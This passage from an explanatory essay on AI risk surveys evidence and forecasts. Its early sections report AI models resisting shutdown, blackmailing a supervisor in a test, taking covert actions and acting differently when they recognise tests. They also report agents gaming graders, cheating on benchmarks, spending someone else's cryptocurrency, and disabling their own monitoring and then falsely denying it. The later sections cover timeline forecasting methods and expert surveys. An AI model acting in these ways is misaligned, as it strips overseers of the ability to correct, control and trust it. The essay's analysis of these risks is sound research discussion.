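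He also suggested, as a joke, that if anyone built a malevolent AI, people could build a narrow AI to destroy it. The AI models that now check other AI models are a modest, serious version of this idea. They catch a lot, but they can fail. In a case from 6 October 2026, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Avoiding shutdown

The most thorough test of whether models accept shutdown produced alarming results, but they depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen leading models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still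 managed to answer further problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

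Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the strongest version with three leading models, but told them that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. All resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, and that they would be wiped. A machine that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this. The models more likely resisted at first because they had a task to finish and no clear instruction to let the shutdown interrupt it.

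Another Google experiment seems to show the opposite. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes interfered when they had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing them. They did so 6.2% of the time, but only 0.2% once the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model. In both experiments, the models may have been behaving as the text seemed to call for, which would explain why they obeyed in the earlier one and acted like a threatened machine in a story in this one.

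LeCun's claim that no machine would resist shutdown without a built-in instinct has therefore failed, since nobody gave o3 such an instinct. Like Russell's coffee robot, it resisted so that it could finish its job. Omohundro's prediction did better, but "special precautions" is vague. He could count the experiment as support whether preventing resistance took a decade of research or only a clear one-sentence instruction, which was enough for most of these models.

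Thorstad adds that only some maths problems were at stake. The case for existential risk depends on machines resisting shutdown even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly damage many goals, so a machine that resists shutdown to finish maths problems might well accept it in that case. He also points out that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair, though it's less comforting that the three most capable models resisted most before they had clear instructions.

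### Deception, and tests that found nothing

Developers have greatly reduced deception where they could measure it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. They then trained two models to read and reason about rules against such conduct before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. The models had also become better at recognising tests, so they may have behaved better partly because they knew they were being tested.

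The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for serious misconduct by placing four of Anthropic's Claude models in 297 simulated research scenarios where they could have sabotaged work on AI safety. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the models did so unprompted. AISI also gave them work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, two other models did so 3% and 4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

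If each of the 297 scenarios is an independent trial, a model that would sabotage 1% of such tasks has about a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁷) of showing no sabotage, so a rate that high is unlikely. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 74% (0.999²⁹⁷). The test therefore can't distinguish a model that never sabotages research from one that does so once in a thousand tasks, and a large company gives its agents far more than a thousand tasks.

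Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that any capable model will disable its monitoring as soon as it can. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on whether this affects the results. He quotes it reasoning that if it cheated in a particular way, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but this reason for doing so might carry less weight outside research.

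Bostrom predicted something like this in 2014 and called it the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, because it would understand that people were watching. This prediction is hard to test, since good behaviour fits it as well as bad behaviour does. Researchers can make progress by reading a model's reasoning, or by setting tests it can't tell from real work, but they can't yet do either reliably. All four Claude models could tell the AISI's scenarios from ordinary use when the institute asked them to, although the question gives the model a hint. When Gemini models recognised a test, they usually behaved better, but some misbehaved because they concluded that the test measured their ability to deceive and that they ought to pass.

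### Do these experiments say anything about ordinary use?

Many of the most striking results come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 4 invented emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A sceptic can say that the model treated the emails as the plot of a thriller and continued the story.

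Google's researchers found some support for this. Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of their simulated scenarios. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* attributes this mainly to role-playing, where the model takes the scenario for fiction and plays the villain, and to excessive goal-seeking, where it pursues its task past unstated limits. The researchers concluded that the models were not "coherently misaligned", meaning they showed no steady hostile purpose. In 2025, after testing its own models and OpenAI's, Anthropic had similarly found none of them "egregiously misaligned", though all behaved in concerning ways in some simulations.

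Role-playing explains away much of the evidence from such tests. The evidence still counts if a model misbehaved because it was pursuing a goal, since companies sell agents to pursue goals. Google's researchers thought that the tendency to pursue goals was getting stronger as models became more capable. Knowing that a model misbehaves only after certain phrases isn't very reassuring either, because real users will eventually type them.

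The best answer to the sceptic comes from misconduct that occurred outside tests designed to elicit it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes such tests but still lists more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated. It also lists a smaller group of incidents from public documents, most of which probably happened during real use. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher complains that AI models do sloppy work and oversell it, but also says these faults are more common and easier to see on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

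By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most of them from May and June. One agent paid for something with someone else's cryptocurrency, after reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned it. Not all of these cases came from ordinary use. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* says that the company found all six cases it disclosed that September during training or evaluation. OpenAI also cautioned, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that individual reports don't show how often such incidents happen.

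Two cases from October are harder to dismiss, because the agents were doing routine coding work for OpenAI's staff. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that both agents weakened the company's monitoring of its AI models. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that each agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, and that one falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

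Over-persistence is a plausible explanation, and it resembles what Google found in Gemini. If it is right, the agents had no goal of escaping supervision, and better instructions and training might correct the fault. But it would also mean that an AI can weaken its own monitoring without any hostile goal, which is the claim made in the early arguments about instrumental convergence.

### Has AI improved suddenly?

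In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project might race far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI could improve itself. Hanson expected many organisations to advance together and borrow from one another. So far AI has developed much more as Hanson expected. Several companies have models of similar ability, and each generation has improved on the last over months or years. But this does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about a machine that can take over AI research. METR's review found that AI could not yet do that.

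Sceptics said more about when the danger would arrive. Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI arriving in the next few hundred years. In 2016 LeCun put any risk "another few decades in the future", and Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, replied that this was probably right and that people like him had been saying so all along. Ten years later OpenAI wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". If the company is right, the danger came sooner than LeCun or Muehlhauser expected. LeCun disagrees, and the few decades he predicted have not yet passed.

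### Will success carry over to a different machine?

Good test results have not always carried over to real work or to the next version of a model. GPT-6 Astra passed the test that OpenAI built after the July attack, yet Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that one of the two agents that weakened monitoring in October ran on Astra. In September OpenAI had cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessors. A company can find a fault and hold a model back, but the fault can also return after developers thought they had reduced it.

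A system with another architecture could differ much more from today's models. These models grasp what people mean because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and people can monitor them partly because they reason in words. LeCun's proposed architecture, which predicts events instead of words, might lack both advantages. Its hard-wired objectives would also make it resemble Soares's broom more closely than any language model does, so some of the early arguments may fit it better than they fit the systems of 2026.

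LeCun expects those objectives to keep the machine safe. He may be right, and engineers could test this on small, weak versions first. But the behaviour of language models, whether they behave well or cheat, would be poor evidence either way.

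## How do forecasters calculate the arrival and the danger of an unbuilt system?

Findings about today's models may not apply to a machine with another architecture. Forecasters therefore estimate when strong AI might arrive from things they can measure without a design, such as how long researchers have been trying to build it, how much computation a human brain performs and how fast existing AI is improving. To estimate the danger, they usually split the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps.

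### Seventy years of failure

AI has been a research field since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had gone 70 years without building strong AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect if they knew how long researchers had been trying and how much effort they had put in, but not how close they were to succeeding.

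Suppose that such a person, before the first year of research, gives it a chance of 1/m of succeeding. It is as if they had already watched m imaginary years and seen one success. Each real year of failure adds a year without adding a success, so after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(m + n). With m = 2 and n = 70, the chance of failing in the next year is 71/72, in the year after that 72/73, and so on. Over 30 more years these multiply to

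71/72 × 72/73 × … × 100/101 = 71/101

because every number except the first and the last cancels. The chance of success is what remains, 30/101, or about 30%. For any m and n, the chance of success within k more years is

k / (m − 1 + n + k)

Setting m to 2 gives the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for cases where people know only how often an event has happened. Someone who applied it to strong AI in 1956 would have reached the absurd conclusion that researchers had an even chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson used lower first-year probabilities instead.

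| Chance given to the first year | Chance within the first ten years | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 1 in 72 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1 in 170 | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 1 in 370 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,070 | 2.7% |

The answer depends largely on the starting assumption. The table also weakens a common argument for doubting that strong AI is near, that people have been promising it for decades. Seventy years of failure should sharply lower the estimate of someone who expected success at once, but someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 would lower it only to 1 in 370.

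Davidson based the starting chance on reference classes. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken at face value, this implies a first-year chance of 1 in 76 and a 17% chance within the next 30 years. But the list leaves out failed projects, because they have no completion time. Davidson considered all the reference classes weak evidence and settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

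Forecasters must also choose what counts as one attempt. Davidson's preferred starting chance gave a 4% chance of strong AI by 2036 when he counted each calendar year from 1956 as an attempt. Counting the work of researchers instead raised this to 8%, and counting growth in computation raised it to 15%, because both were growing so fast that many more attempts would fit into the years ahead. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. A reader of the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to assign probabilities to the amounts of effort the task might need, and that other ways would give similar results.

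This method assumes nothing about the design, so it suits a machine that nobody knows how to build. But it also leaves out any sign of progress, so a forecaster who used only this formula would give the same answer whether AI could barely hold a conversation or was proving famous theorems. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best AI was far from human ability, but by 2026 it makes them look too low.

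### How much computation does a mind need?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that people could produce such AI by training a large enough neural network, and that the human brain offers some guide to how large is enough.

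Forecasters start by estimating how fast a computer would have to run to match the brain, commonly about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. A person reaches adulthood in less than a billion (10⁹) seconds, so the brain performs at most about 10²⁴ operations while learning what an adult knows. This is the lowest anchor for the computation needed to train such a system. The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, includes all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems, on the theory that evolution was part of the training. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data large neural networks need.

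A forecaster then asks when somebody could afford that much computation. The answer depends on how quickly chips get cheaper, how much companies will spend, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result. Suppose that the largest training runs now use 10²⁶ operations and that strong AI needs 10³¹ with today's algorithms, or 100,000 times as many. If companies triple their computation every year and better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by a factor of about four each year and closes in a little over eight years. With the evolution anchor, closing the gap would take 25 years, assuming that companies could keep tripling their computation for that long. With the lifetime anchor, companies have already passed the requirement.

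In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. That ten-year shift is large for two years but modest compared with the range of the anchors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, so an estimate for the brain is a poor guide to what a machine that works differently would need. Recent evidence partly supports him. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

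Cotra allowed for better algorithms, so Kaplan's statement doesn't refute the method, but it makes the result depend on the input that is hardest to forecast. In the example above, if algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year, the gap closes in about five years instead of eight. Analysts can predict the supply of chips from factories under construction, but they have no comparable way to predict ideas. Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

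### Extending a trend

A forecaster can avoid the brain altogether by measuring what AI can do and extending the line. The best-known measure comes from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's pace of development. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

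chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, and has nothing to do with how long the agent works.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Those two figures make b about 0.8. The same curve implies that the model is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person three or four minutes, although METR has too few short tasks to measure this properly.

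In METR's older fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every 129 days. An update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

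At this rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, a factor of 50 or 5.6 doublings, in 20 months, by the middle of 2028. It is harder to decide which horizon would amount to strong AI. Models would reach a month of work in about seven months and a project of 100 working years in less than four years. Because the trend is exponential, even a large disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by only a few years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether the trend continues and whether it measures the right thing.

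Trends do stop. Airliners became several times faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, but except for Concorde, which airlines retired in 2003, they have hardly gained any speed since. Someone who had extended the early trend would have expected passengers to cross the Atlantic in minutes by now. METR found no sign of its own curve flattening, but a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential early on.

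### Is METR's horizon the right measure?

The measurements are uncertain. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 61 hours, Metavert reports, and only five of the 228 tasks in the older set took people 16 hours or more. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success, but METR considered neither figure robust.

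In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against anyone else, and mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. METR acknowledges these differences and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people to set its human baseline, and that the sample was biased.

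Data from real work support the objection. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, agents managed tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, yet estimates from benchmarks were 33 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project may do the same job up to ten times faster.

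A fixed 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it amounts to five doublings, or a delay of 18 months. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI rose much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. A few months of data from one company can't prove that the gap will keep growing, but if the pattern continues, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will take over real research.

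Work that requires judgement also makes forecasting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have no equally good signal for whether a research question is promising. A model might therefore reach a one-year horizon on tasks a computer can check and still fall short of strong AI.

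The trend could also bend upwards, because companies use AI to improve AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam mentions two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings as a sign that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research dramatically, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.)

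### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has tried to account for the way better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its AI Futures Model is a computer simulation that includes this feedback. The first milestone in the model is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

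The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. In 2026 its makers added two other methods, one based on companies' revenue and one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They now trust uplift most, because nobody can say what time horizon would allow a company to do without programmers.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and a simple version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in mid-2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028. But a METR study had found uplifts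 as low as 1.04, probably an underestimate. Starting from 0.04 instead of 1, the growth takes more than twice as long, and the date moves to early 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three routes gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the project team admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without realising it. The team's comparison of *AI 2027* with real events is more useful. By the team's own grading, events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That is a good result for a detailed scenario, although a year or so is a short test.

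Another author, Brendan Halstead, used the model to calculate a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, then lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. All these forecasts assume that no government or company slows development. Even a perfect automated coder wouldn't be strong AI, so the model needs further assumptions about how research would speed up once coding was automated.

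### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

These dates don't show how dangerous strong AI would be. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential attempt to calculate the danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand their own position in the world, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

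| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
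| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without publishing new figures for each step. Many people would now treat the first two steps as settled, because companies are selling AI agents. Doing so gives a similar number, since the probabilities of the other four steps multiply to just under 10%.

This approach is useful because a critic can see exactly where to disagree. LeCun, for instance, could accept the first two figures and put the third close to zero. Unlike the arrival forecasts, the method assumes that the machine will be an agent and that the danger will come from its pursuit of power. It leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a dictator using AI that works perfectly.

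### Correlated steps

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This is difficult, because a world in which the early steps come true may be unlike the one the forecaster had in mind. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump an even chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won. Surviving the first stages showed that Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chances at the remaining stages were better than even.

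The steps to an AI catastrophe are probably connected in the same way. If powerful systems seek power despite their makers' efforts to prevent it, people probably don't understand them well, and might fail to contain them for the same reason.

Averaging several people's estimates for each step can hide connections between the steps. If a pessimist gives each of two steps a 90% probability and an optimist gives each 10%, their overall probabilities are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the estimates for each step first gives 50% for both steps, and the overall probability falls to 25%.

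Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying a long chain of probabilities also biases the result downwards, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Ten steps at 90% each come to 35%, and twenty come to 12%. The same bias can raise the estimated risk, since someone who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each 80%, gets a 74% chance of disaster. A sensible check is to do the calculation for both disaster and survival, and to compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole.

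### Does uncertainty about the steps lower the risk?

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject. He asked them to estimate the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, both directly and step by step, assuming that somebody builds strong AI. Their average estimates for the steps multiplied to 18.7%, while their direct estimates averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplied estimates would be lower if multiplying biases the result downwards, but the survey can't establish the cause of the gap.

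Bates's main argument was that the uncertainty in each step matters more than people realise. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the whole product low, because the other answers can't exceed 100% and so can't raise it. About half of the products were below 3%, and roughly one in 20 was 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates gave as his best estimate of the risk.

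The geometric mean is the wrong average for estimating the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose a new drug has either a 0.1% or a 40% chance of killing you, and you think both equally likely. Your chance of dying if you take it is the ordinary average, about 20%. The geometric mean is only 2%, and an insurer who used it to set premiums for many such drugs would go bankrupt. When a computer picks the answers for the steps independently, the ordinary average of the products must be close to the product of the averages, which was 18.7%, so modelling the uncertainty has not lowered the overall chance of catastrophe.

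If the respondents' opinions are any guide, the method shows that we probably face a small risk but may face an enormous one, so it would be valuable to find out which. Bates stressed this spread of possible risks over any single figure. He also warned that the method breaks down when steps are correlated, because mixing one person's answer to the first step with another's to the second loses any connection that either person saw between the steps.

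### How good are long-range forecasts of technology?

There is little evidence on how well such forecasting methods work over decades. Luke Muehlhauser looked for it in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered likely by 2000. When Richard Albright had the list checked in 2002, fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright linked this success to long, steady trends in the underlying technology, such as the falling cost of computing. This is some support for extending trends, at least those that have already lasted for decades, whereas METR's trend has lasted for about seven years.

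Hardware can improve as fast as forecasters expect without producing the intelligence they predicted from it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected a supercomputer with human-level intelligence by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed several years before 2010, but none had human-level intelligence.

Forecasts of strong AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much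 like old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence that people chose dates just within their own lifetimes, though they had expected to find it.

The pattern suggests that the forecasters knew little about the date. It doesn't show that strong AI is far away, because someone who predicts it "in twenty years" every year will be wrong for a long time but eventually right if it can be built. Most of those predictions also rested on personal judgement, as do recent surveys and forecasting tournaments. An explicit calculation can be just as wrong, but readers can find which input to correct. When Cotra brought the median forward by ten years, for example, other people could see which assumptions had changed and argue about them.

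## What do experts and skilled forecasters predict, and how accurate have they been?

Many people estimate the risk from strong AI by weighing what they know and naming a number, without an explicit calculation. Researchers have collected thousands of these judgements from people who build AI and people who have predicted other events unusually well.

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. It wrote to people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences, and 2,778 replied. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending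 on the question's wording.

The phrasing of the question affected the dates much more. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of it moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

Critics also questioned the sample. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The organisers offered payment and said little in the invitation about the questions, which should have reduced this bias but couldn't remove it. There is also no particular reason to expect someone who is good at training neural networks to be good at predicting what the world will look like in 2100.

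### A tournament for forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, in this case mostly on geopolitical questions.

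The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups placed most of the risk of extinction after 2030. For extinction by that year, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was one in a million.

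Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters, so a different group of experts could easily have given different medians. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, which is very hard to bring about when people live on remote islands and in bunkers. A future with machines ruling over a million surviving humans would not have counted. Another critic noticed that the background reading listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number.

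Nobody can reward forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so FRI rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it may also reward them for knowing what their colleagues believe.

### How accurate were they?

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score those forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table uses figures from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

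| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems performed at that level in July 2025.

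The four results are evidence that the experts are better at forecasting AI, so someone who had trusted the groups equally might now want to trust the experts more. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models lay behind all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

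Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither generally underestimated technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to report medians.

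People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, which is the most important result for the debate about extinction. A person can foresee that AI will solve hard mathematics problems without knowing whether it will harm anyone. Sceptics therefore can't support the figure of 0.38% by saying that the best forecasters gave the lowest numbers, and the superforecasters' error about the Olympiad isn't enough reason for worried people to dismiss it.

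Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about the much nearer future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In the tournament, they were forecasting as far as 2100, which was 78 years away.

AI systems have now caught up with human forecasters on these shorter questions. One won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that the margin was far too small to rule out luck. These results may not carry over to questions about extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI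 tested AI about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. No human or AI forecaster has a track record on questions about the end of the century.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert put it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

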